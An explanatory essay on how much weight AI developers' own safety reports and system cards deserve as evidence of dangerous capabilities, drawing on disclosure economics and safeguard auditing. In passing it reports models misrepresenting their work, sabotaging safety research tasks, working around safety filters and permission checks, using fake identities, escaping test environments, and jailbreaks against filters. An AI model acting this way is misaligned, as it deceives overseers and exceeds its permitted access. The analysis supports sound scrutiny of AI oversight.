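# AI developers' own safety reports as evidence of dangerous capabilities

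## Safety reports and the cases where nobody else can test the model

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety reports, which are documents that describe a model's risks, tests and safeguards. The most familiar kind is the system card, a technical report released with the model. The card that the developer Anthropic published in June 2026 is more than 300 pages long. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all of its models, and it uses each new system card to explain how the latest model changes the overall assessment.

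A developer writes its safety report under a safety framework, a standing policy that names capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had kept a promise from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework. California now requires the largest developers to publish one.

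The developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These test whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. The results depend a good deal on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, retries and extra training. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a capability from causing harm, such as a misuse filter, an access limit or monitoring.

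### From threshold to safeguard

The cyber chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release with extra safeguards, and provides Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners.

Anthropic's framework defines two tiers of cyber risk. A model in Tier 1 gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, but needs a human to carry out a large operation. A model in Tier 2 can run such operations entirely by itself and develop new attack methods during them.

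Anthropic then tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, because the risk depends on the ability of the underlying model. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model received a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and had 300 turns to build a working attack. An automatic checker counted how many of 16 steps it completed, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 steps and reached the last step on more than half of the flaws. In a second round, the test software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early, a very small-scale form of elicitation, and the average rose to 10.75. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model already on general release, averaged 5.56.

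Under Anthropic's general procedure, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the findings mean for the company's risk assessment. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1.

It nevertheless gave Fable 5 a new two-stage safeguard. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On ExploitBench, these filters flagged 407 of 410 runs.

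Anthropic had discretion over both the model's tier and the safeguards it added. The framework describes the tiers in words, so an average of 10.75 steps does not by itself determine which of the two a model belongs in. The tier did not require the new filters, which Anthropic added because the scores were strong. Someone who had read the framework and seen every score still could not have predicted what the company would do.

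### Who else may look

An outside evaluator is any organisation other than the developer that tests the model or examines the developer's claims. Some are government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK institute, which dates from 2023, tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with the developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

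Specialist research groups do similar work. For example, the non-profit METR measures how well models carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour. Commercial firms also take part, including the consultancy Deloitte, which supplied a panel that tested whether Mythos 5 could help with biological weapons. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it within the limits of its safeguards.

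Outside testing is more limited than it may seem. Anthropic wrote in its June card that it had run most of the evaluations in-house, and it repeated this in September in its *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Every outside test also requires access to the model, and in 2026 access failed in several ways.

### How the developer becomes the only source

The clearest case is a model that the developer withholds from general release. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in June it at first limited Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software. Under these restrictions, testers could not use the models without an invitation.

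Invited outsiders did test the model. The UK institute tested its cyber abilities and attacked its safeguards, METR examined its capacity for AI research, and the testing company Andon Labs contributed to the study of its behaviour. A public bounty had produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK institute made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a brief initial window.

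However, the institute's findings appeared in Anthropic's own card, where Anthropic controls the framing. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, highlighted the finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers objected that Anthropic had put this under a reassuring headline. Anthropic's defence was that the testers had written the first steps of the sabotage themselves and then watched whether the model continued, which Anthropic did not consider actively dangerous.

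For part of June, even that route was closed. Simula recounts that a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shut them down for every user to comply. On 27 June, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that selected organisations were getting Mythos back.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that independent testers could not properly measure Fable 5 in June 2026, even though it was on public sale. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. When a prompt triggered a filter, testers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had asked for Opus 4.8 to answer instead. In Anthropic's own applications, the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic. The coding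 tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had been scoring.

Outside evaluators responded to Fable 5's restrictions in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a composite of ten tests, published a blended score in which Opus 4.8 stepped in on roughly 8 percent of tasks. Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56 percent and came 94th. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 does graduate-level science. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, refusals occurred on about 35 percent of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep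 their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its private questions.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's product heads, explaining that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95 percent of sessions never triggered a filter. That may well be a reasonable tradeoff for ordinary users, but the filters block the very subjects that anyone checking a claim about dangerous capabilities needs to ask about. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, which leaves outsiders able to test only the filters themselves.

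The Simula researchers found that, in the first days, one safeguard lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. This appears to be the filter on AI development, which Anthropic had changed by 11 June so that it openly passes requests to an Opus model. Before the change, a tester could have recorded a lowered score with no sign that the safeguard had affected it.

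The September models partly eased the problem. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access, and Anthropic reports around 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5, according to tbreak, a technology site. Fable 5.1 still blocks exploit writing, so an outsider with ordinary access could not repeat ExploitBench on it.

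A developer can also decline a test. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the UK institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models for the first time. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would conduct such reviews in future.

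Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" while it worked with the US government to widen access. The British Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The institute had reported in July that Mythos 5 used fake identities during a cyber test, but Anthropic had not said why it excluded the institute or linked the decision to that finding, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

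A possible explanation came out on 24 September. Citing Politico, Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That fits Anthropic's wording about US organisations. It fits less well with the UK institute's testing of OpenAI's Astra model in the week Mythos 5.1 launched, which Jones mentions, unless US officials had already finished testing Astra. It is therefore uncertain whether Anthropic chose to decline or gave way to the US government.

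On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said he was "very confident" of testing the latest models. But according to Stan, he added that a country reliant on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Some outside testing was lost in September, but not all of it. METR tested Mythos 5.1, as did other outside partners, one of which saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. But a government assessment of the model's cyber abilities was missing. Anthropic's June card has a section on capability tests by the UK institute, while the corresponding chapter of the September card lists four benchmarks and has no such section.

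The last kind of case would remain even if every evaluator had full use of the model, because some of the evidence comes from the developer's own training runs and workplace. One threshold in Anthropic's framework covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. In June 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold because its staff, after using the model extensively before release, did not find it close to replacing them, and because Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress that it could attribute to AI.

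It backed the first reason with examples from daily work. In one, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. In another, it claimed to have tested something from end to end when it had not. METR's separate tests pointed to the same conclusion. But no test of a model can measure how fast Anthropic's research is moving, so the public has to rely on the company's own account of that.

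The same holds for behaviour during training and internal use. Anthropic reported that, during training, Mythos 5 reasoned more often than earlier models about how its work would be graded. In September it reported that monitoring of internal use had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. These findings are more credible because they are unflattering to Anthropic. Outsiders still cannot check the counts, and *Behold Mythos!*, another article from The Batch's publisher, lists the training data and methods of the June models as undisclosed.

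### What developers publish and what they promise

How much a reader learns from a safety report depends heavily on the company. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had reported about their leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's R1.

| Subject of the tests | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
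|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Scope and methods | Mentioned, without scope or methods | Scope and benchmarks | No results |
| Cyberattack | Scope and methods | Scope, methods in outline | Scope and benchmarks | Nothing |
| Automated AI research | Scope and methods | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deception and misalignment | Scope and methods (Google DeepMind's methods in a separate paper) | Nothing | Scope and benchmarks | Nothing |

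Those models are old now, but more recent comparisons suggest that even the fullest reports leave much that outsiders cannot check. Simula's researchers compared Anthropic's June card with cards from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these relied on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable in the public interface. They found similar practices at the other two companies, and credited Anthropic with saying more than either about rival models and about test answers that had leaked into training data. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examined eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and also observed that the most important evidence for a decision can stay inside the company.

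Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of the frameworks behind the reports against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary) on each criterion. The median total was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, while Google DeepMind scored 20 and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

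Vague wording accounted for many of the points the companies lost. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The 18 percent figure reflects what the companies' frameworks commit them to on paper, not how safe the companies are. A careless company with a detailed policy will outscore a careful one that writes little down. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The score also doesn't measure the quality of a commitment. A developer can earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to catch anything before release.

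Two smaller cautions apply to the ranking. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third, and Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

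## How much weight a developer's own report deserves

A vendor finding is a result that a developer obtained and reported about its own model and that no independent party has checked. The developer's staff know things that nobody else knows, but the company gains or loses by what readers come to believe. Such a finding is still evidence, and a reader can judge how much weight it deserves by asking what the developer would have reported if the facts had been different.

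Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the question a precise form. A reader starts with some odds that a claim is true. The reader then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the report would be if the claim were true with how probable the same report would be if the claim were false:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) ÷ P(report if the claim is false)

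*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) builds a general theory of favourable and unfavourable news on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a signal is under different possible truths. Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth, and such a signal should leave beliefs unchanged. A developer's incentives affect how likely it is to publish a reassuring report, both when its model is dangerous and when it is not. If it would publish the same report in either case, the report is neutral, even if every sentence in it is true.

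### A reassuring report

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model can write working attacks on a web browser, so the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation that detects the ability 90 percent of the time when the model has it and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. The developer reports a negative result. A model with the ability would get this result 10 percent of the time, and a model without it 95 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10/95, the odds fall to 0.045, and the reader should now put the chance at about 4 percent.

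That is a large change for one report from an interested party, and it depends on the test being sound. Suppose the testers tried a few prompts and gave up, so the test catches the ability only 40 percent of the time. A capable model then gets a negative result 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 60/95, and belief falls only to about 21 percent. An honest developer could publish the same sentence in both cases, and a reader can tell them apart only if the developer describes its elicitation in enough detail.

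Now suppose that the developer also omits half of the results that show the capability, and that readers can't tell an omission from a clean result. The developer might, for example, adjust the test, run it again and publish only the later figure. A capable model then gets a clean report 80 percent of the time, because the test misses the capability 60 percent of the time and the developer omits half of the remaining 40 percent. An incapable model gets a clean report 97.5 percent of the time. A clean report therefore lowers a reader's belief that the model is capable by only four points, to about 26 percent.

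An outside evaluator then runs a sound test, with the original 90 and 5 percent rates, and also gets a negative result. If the two tests' errors are independent, the reader can multiply the two ratios, and belief drops from 26 percent to about 4. The outside test alone would have lowered it from 30 percent to just over 4, so the developer's report contributes less than one percentage point.

An outside evaluation adds much more evidence if its errors are independent of the developer's. An evaluator who reran the developer's own weak test with the same prompts would miss whatever the developer missed. The rerun would rule out a hidden adverse result, but belief would only return to 21 percent.

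### An alarming report

The same reader, again starting from 30 percent, hears the developer announce that its model does have the ability. Suppose the company would announce this 90 percent of the time if it were true. If a false announcement would hurt the company so much that it would make one only 2 percent of the time when the ability is absent, the ratio is 45 and the reader's belief rises to about 95 percent. If the company welcomes the publicity and would make a false announcement 30 percent of the time, the ratio is 3 and belief rises only to about 56 percent.

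The company's readiness to admit real dangers matters much less. In the costly case, lowering the chance that it would report a real danger from 90 percent to 60 would still leave belief at about 93 percent. The likelihood of the same announcement appearing if it were false matters more, and a false announcement need not be dishonest. A team that has just watched its model do something startling may sincerely overrate it, and a company that benefits from the excitement has little reason to slow the team down.

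### Why silence should count as bad news

In these examples, the developer's habits are fixed. Economists who study disclosure ask which habits would last once readers understood them, and their best-known result is surprisingly optimistic.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted them, and the seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller stays silent, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have promised at least three. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so reveals the exact number.

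Milgrom reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker. He described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism", meaning that the buyer presumes any missing information is unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than to disclose everything.

This argument holds only if proof is free, readers know the sender has the information, and readers are sceptical. AI developers and their readers often don't meet these conditions. If the argument did hold for AI, nobody would need to force developers to publish their evaluations, because readers would treat every gap in a safety report as a failed test and developers would fill the gaps to avoid that.

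A developer's claim that its model gives attackers no meaningful help is hard to prove. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can easily check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world, and the developer's claim is closer to the boast. To prove it, the developer would have to let outsiders repeat the tests, and to prove the opposite it might have to reveal a working attack. When proof is this hard, a silent company may have decent news that wasn't worth the trouble of proving, so readers can't assume the worst from its silence.

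The condition that the sender is known to be informed is even weaker. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One of his answers is that investors can't be sure the manager has any such information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* has a similar example, in which a quality test is occasionally inconclusive. Sellers announce good results but keep quiet about bad ones, letting buyers suppose that the test was inconclusive.

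The browser example shows how much a developer can gain from this. Suppose the company uses the weak test, publishes every clean result and hides every adverse one. If readers know that it ran the test, they can infer that a missing result was adverse, and they should raise their belief from 30 to 77 percent. Publishing the result would have had the same effect, so the company gains nothing by hiding it. But if the company runs the test only half the time, and outsiders don't know when, most missing results mean only that the test wasn't run. Readers who see no result should then raise their belief only to about 36 percent. A reliable list of the tests the company had run would be enough for an outsider to work out every result it hid.

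Milgrom noted this limit in his model, which lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested but did not pursue a version in which nobody can check how many pieces of data the salesman holds. That version describes a safety report fairly well, because outsiders don't know how many evaluations a developer ran or how many times it ran each one.

He did work out what happens when the buyer can absorb only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the sceptical buyer assumes that each omitted item is no better than the worst one shown. Even a card of more than 300 pages is a selection in this sense. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) later gave the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer should still wonder about the charts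 the salesman didn't show.

The last condition, that readers are sceptical, can be tested experimentally. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback on their judgements.

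Regulators and security researchers may be warier than the laboratory players. But the players were too trusting because they lacked repeated feedback, and people who read safety reports normally lack it too. A reader who assumes that a missing evaluation went well will seldom learn if it didn't.

### When nobody can check the words

Much of a safety report consists of judgements that readers can neither verify nor penalise, such as a statement that the remaining risk is low. Economists call such claims cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative, but only coarsely, because the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under their assumptions, cheap talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

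For example, suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the developer wants readers to believe a level 0.1 below the true one. It can't credibly report exact figures, because it would understate them and readers would adjust for that. It can credibly say whether the level is above or below 0.7. Readers then assume the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.85 or 0.35. When the true level is 0.7, the developer wants readers to believe 0.6, which is halfway between the two midpoints, so it has no reason to misreport which side of 0.7 the level is on. If there were more than two ranges, it would sometimes prefer to report the range below the true one.

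The reassuring message covers a much wider range than the alarming one, so a reader learns less from it. If the developer wants belief to be 0.25 or more below the truth, even the two-message scale stops being informative, and readers should ignore what the developer says.

### Admissions against interest

People often trust a statement more when it hurts the person who makes it. Courts sometimes accept second-hand statements that do so, on the theory that people seldom damage themselves with a claim they don't believe. Such a statement corresponds to the case in the alarming example where the false-announcement rate is 2 percent and belief rises to 95 percent.

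An AI developer that announces a dangerous capability may well hurt its own business. Customers may stay away, regulators may take an interest, and a company that withholds the model from general release gives up sales. But the announcement also advertises the most powerful product on the market, which can attract investors and customers. It may also help the company get rules it wants, such as ones that a large firm can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. The admission is against the company's interest only if the harm to the company outweighs these benefits.

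It also depends on the audience. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) says that a firm will want to disclose different things to an investor than to a tax authority or regulator. It also gives the example of a politician deciding whether to release old tax returns, who can't tell whether voters would prefer a high income, as a mark of success, or a low one that excuses a small tax bill. According to the post, such uncertainty alone doesn't stop readers from drawing conclusions from silence, as long as they can still rank senders by how much each would expect to gain from disclosure. Outsiders disagree about that ranking for claims about AI danger.

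Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give the example of a firm that wants its bond-raters to think it profitable and its union to think it poor. Neither audience could believe the firm in private, because it would tell the bond-raters it was profitable and the union it was poor, whatever the truth. In public, a lie that helped the firm with one audience would hurt it with the other, so both may believe the firm.

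Investors and regulators can fill those roles. In a hypothetical case, a developer that announces a real danger gains 5 units from excited investors and loses 2 to regulation. The loss is modest because tighter controls also prevent accidents that the company would have to pay for. The developer gains 3 overall, so it makes the announcement. A false announcement would gain only 2, because investors would soon be disappointed, and lose 5 to pointless controls. The developer would lose 3 overall, so it keeps quiet when there is no danger, and readers can believe the announcements it does make. But if investors rewarded a false alarm with 6 instead of 2, the developer would gain by announcing a danger whether or not one existed, and readers could not tell from its announcement whether the danger was real.

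Farrell and Gibbons also describe the reverse problem, which they call subversion. A speaker who would be honest with one audience in private can't be honest in public, because the other audience's reaction matters too much. A developer might tell a regulator about a weakness that it would never put in a document its investors read. A confidential report could therefore be more informative about such weaknesses than a published one.

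Asking whether the company would have gained from an admission if it were false is a better test than asking whether the admission is unflattering. Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broke permission checks is fairly credible by this test, since it's hard to see what the company would gain by inventing it. The stories of sloppy work by Mythos 5 are more ambiguous. They made the product look bad, but Anthropic used them to support its judgement that the model could not yet replace its researchers, which was a convenient conclusion for the company. The stories may be true, but their unflattering tone isn't a reason to believe the conclusion Anthropic drew from them.

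### The case for trusting the developer

Developers can reasonably reply to this suspicion that nobody knows the model better. Their staff can remove its safeguards, give it extra training and watch it for months. In the browser example, the developer may have the 90 percent test, while an outsider with a short deadline and a filtered version of the model has the 40 percent one. If the developer always publishes its results, a negative result from its test would lower the probability that the model has the capability to 4 percent, while a negative from the outsider's weaker test would lower it only to 21 percent, despite the outsider's independence.

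Developers also have reasons not to lie. They release models repeatedly, and a company caught lying about one will struggle to persuade readers about the next and may face lawsuits. Hundreds of employees may know the real results, and any of them could talk. These pressures make a false report less likely, and they are a sound reason to trust a specific, checkable statement more than a vague one.

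Fear of exposure has only a modest effect in the example. Suppose it leads the developer to leave out a tenth of adverse results instead of half. After a clean report, belief that the model has the dangerous capability then falls from 26 percent to about 22. The remaining gap between that figure and the 4 percent for a sound test comes from weak elicitation. A company that tested half-heartedly but reported the results accurately has told no lie for a court or a whistleblower to expose. Penalties for concealment might even make matters worse by giving companies a reason to avoid tests they expect to fail.

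Grossman's paper suggests a partial remedy. Buyers can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can substitute for proof of quality. Buyers should then be suspicious of any seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly agree to pay for specified harms if its safety claims proved wrong. A bounty for anyone who defeats a model's safeguards is a limited version of this, although it covers only failures that someone finds and reports.

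Outside testing can lead a developer to reveal more or less than it otherwise would. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that, under some conditions, one party's openness encourages another's when hiding or falsifying information is costly. When disclosing verifiable information costs money, each party tends to reveal less because others are revealing more, and an additional source can leave the reader worse off. An outside evaluator is therefore more useful when hiding information is expensive and disclosing it is cheap.

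### Two simple rules

Few readers will estimate likelihood ratios for every page of a system card, so a rule of thumb would be useful. The obvious one is to take the developer's word. The computer scientist Cal Newport proposed the opposite in April 2026, after Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as too good at finding software flaws for general release. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he argued that people should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone can verify them independently.

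A reader who discounts a report completely treats it as neutral and keeps the original estimate of 30 percent. The table compares both rules, in their pure form, with the results of the invented example.

| The developer's report | Belief from the likelihood ratio | Taking its word | Discounting it completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, sound test | 4% | 0% | 30% |
| Negative, weak elicitation | 21% | 0% | 30% |
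| Negative, weak elicitation, half of adverse results left out | 26% | 0% | 30% |
| Alarm that the company would rarely make if false | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Alarm that the company would often make if false | 56% | 100% | 30% |

Taking the developer's word works tolerably when the test is sound or a false alarm would be costly. It fails badly when a poor test finds no danger, because it dismisses a danger that may well be real. Newport's rule is nearly right for those results, but it is off by 65 points when a developer reports a danger and a false alarm would be costly.

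Newport would presumably reject the assumption behind that last figure. He quotes the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's releases to iPhone launches except that "the product is existential dread". If a company would announce a danger 90 percent of the time when it is real and 80 percent of the time when it isn't, an announcement should raise belief in the danger only from 30 percent to about 33 percent, and Newport's rule is close to correct. He and more trusting readers disagree mostly about how often a company would announce a false danger. General suspicion of AI companies doesn't settle that, because the rate can differ between a press release and a detailed result that outsiders will soon be able to check.

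Newport's rule does less harm once a good outside test arrives. After the publicity-prone alarm, a positive result from a sound and independent test would bring the likelihood-ratio reader to 96 percent and Newport's reader to 89 percent, while a negative result would bring them to 12 and 4 percent. The rule does the most harm before then, while people who maintain important software have to decide whether to prepare. A costly round of repairs may be worth starting at 56 percent, and it might be at 30 percent too, since the decision depends on the damage as well as the odds. For facts that only the developer can observe, such as the pace of its own research, an outside test may never come.

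Newport doesn't follow the rule strictly himself. To argue that Mythos Preview was only an incremental advance, he cites Anthropic's own scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 66.6 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6. This use is defensible because a company promoting a new model has little reason to understate its score. Outside evidence needs the same scrutiny. One of Newport's readers pointed out in a comment that, in a test he had cited against Anthropic, the researchers had shown small models the vulnerable code directly, often with hints.

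## A capability finding is not a verified safeguard

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports in its overview that the model has reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the higher of the two thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. It also reports that OpenAI now monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers let it use tools. A good demonstration would go a long way towards proving the capability claim, but the monitoring claim could be true even if the monitor misses most of what it should catch. The two findings therefore don't deserve equal weight, even though the same company published them in the same document.

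### Four kinds of statement

Safety reports mix four kinds of statement about a dangerous task: that the model can do it, that the model can't do it, that a safeguard against it exists, and that the safeguard works in practice.

One demonstration is enough to prove that a model can do something, however many earlier attempts failed, provided that someone else can reproduce it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. If an outsider gives the model the same flaws and gets the same working attacks, that settles whether the model can exploit them. The result is fairly narrow, though. On ExploitBench the model receives the vulnerable code and the patch, whereas OpenAI explains the Critical level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected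 systems" without a person guiding each step. Proving that a model can do this across many systems takes more than one demonstration.

The claim that a model can't do X covers every prompt, tool, budget and number of retries that anyone might use, but testers can try only some of these. One success disproves the claim, while each failure only makes it more plausible, and how much more depends on how hard the testers tried.

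An inspector can check whether a safeguard such as a filter exists by looking at the developer's configuration and sending traffic through to see whether the filter runs. The main difficulty is scope, since a filter can run on some of the developer's systems and not on others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later wrote that it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, based on retrospective testing. If that is right, the safeguards existed but were not in place where the agents were running.

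The claim that a safeguard works in use is harder to establish, because it covers every attack that anyone may try for as long as the product is on sale. A high success rate can mislead here. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter in Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak that had prompted the US export controls "in over 99% of cases". Suppose that 1 percent of attempts get through, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

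1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to 63 percent for 100 attempts and 95 percent for 300. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may well ban the account long before the three-hundredth, so these figures are only illustrative. They do show why an average block rate can't tell a reader whether a persistent attacker will succeed. OpenAI used a better measure in some of its jailbreak tests on Astra. For a budget of n attempts, it counted the model as successful only if the model avoided giving unsafe help in all n.

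Even that measure covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI updated the card's alignment section to caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The exact wording of a safeguard claim also matters. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that internal and external testing had found no universal jailbreak. CyberScoop pointed out that the company did not say whether testers had found partial ones. Three days later, the export-control directive took the model offline. If the jailbreak behind the directive was only partial, Anthropic's statement was still true.

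### Design on one date, operation over a period

Accountants who audit computer systems have long distinguished controls that exist from controls that work. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on the controls that a service company, such as a cloud provider, uses to protect customers' data. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months.

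For example, a company may promise to cut off departing employees' access within a day. The type 1 auditor reads the procedure and checks that the company has set it up. The type 2 auditor takes a sample of people who left during the period and checks when each lost access.

A verified control is a safeguard that an independent party has examined and found to exist and to work over a stated period and scope. This is close to the type 2 standard. A type 1 report on a misuse filter would establish only that the filter existed on a given date and was sensibly designed.

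OpenAI does have a type 2 report, but apparently on a different subject. According to a third-party product listing, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's trust portal offers SOC 2 Type 2 documentation. The listing puts this under data handling, next to log retention periods and the countries where OpenAI can store data. A buyer may reasonably take such a report as evidence that OpenAI looks after customers' data, but not that Astra will refuse to help with a cyberattack.

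Nobody could simply extend the type 2 method to misuse safeguards, because these safeguards change too fast. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. Anthropic changed its filter on AI development within two days. It suspended the model on 12 June, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Bike4Mind's archive page for the system card. The model returned at the start of July with a new filter. On 7 August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The model's successor came out on 1 September. An auditor covering those twelve weeks would have had to describe several different safeguards, each in place only briefly.

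It can be hard to tell which version of the safeguards a later statement refers to. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic describes the biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 as the same ones "we deployed with Claude Fable 5". That could mean the June filters or the much looser ones from August.

An AI model's filter also faces attackers, who look for inputs on which it fails, share what works, and try something else once the developer has blocked it. Departing employees don't try to outwit the auditor's sample in this way. A good record over the last six months is therefore weaker evidence about the next six for a filter than for an ordinary office control.

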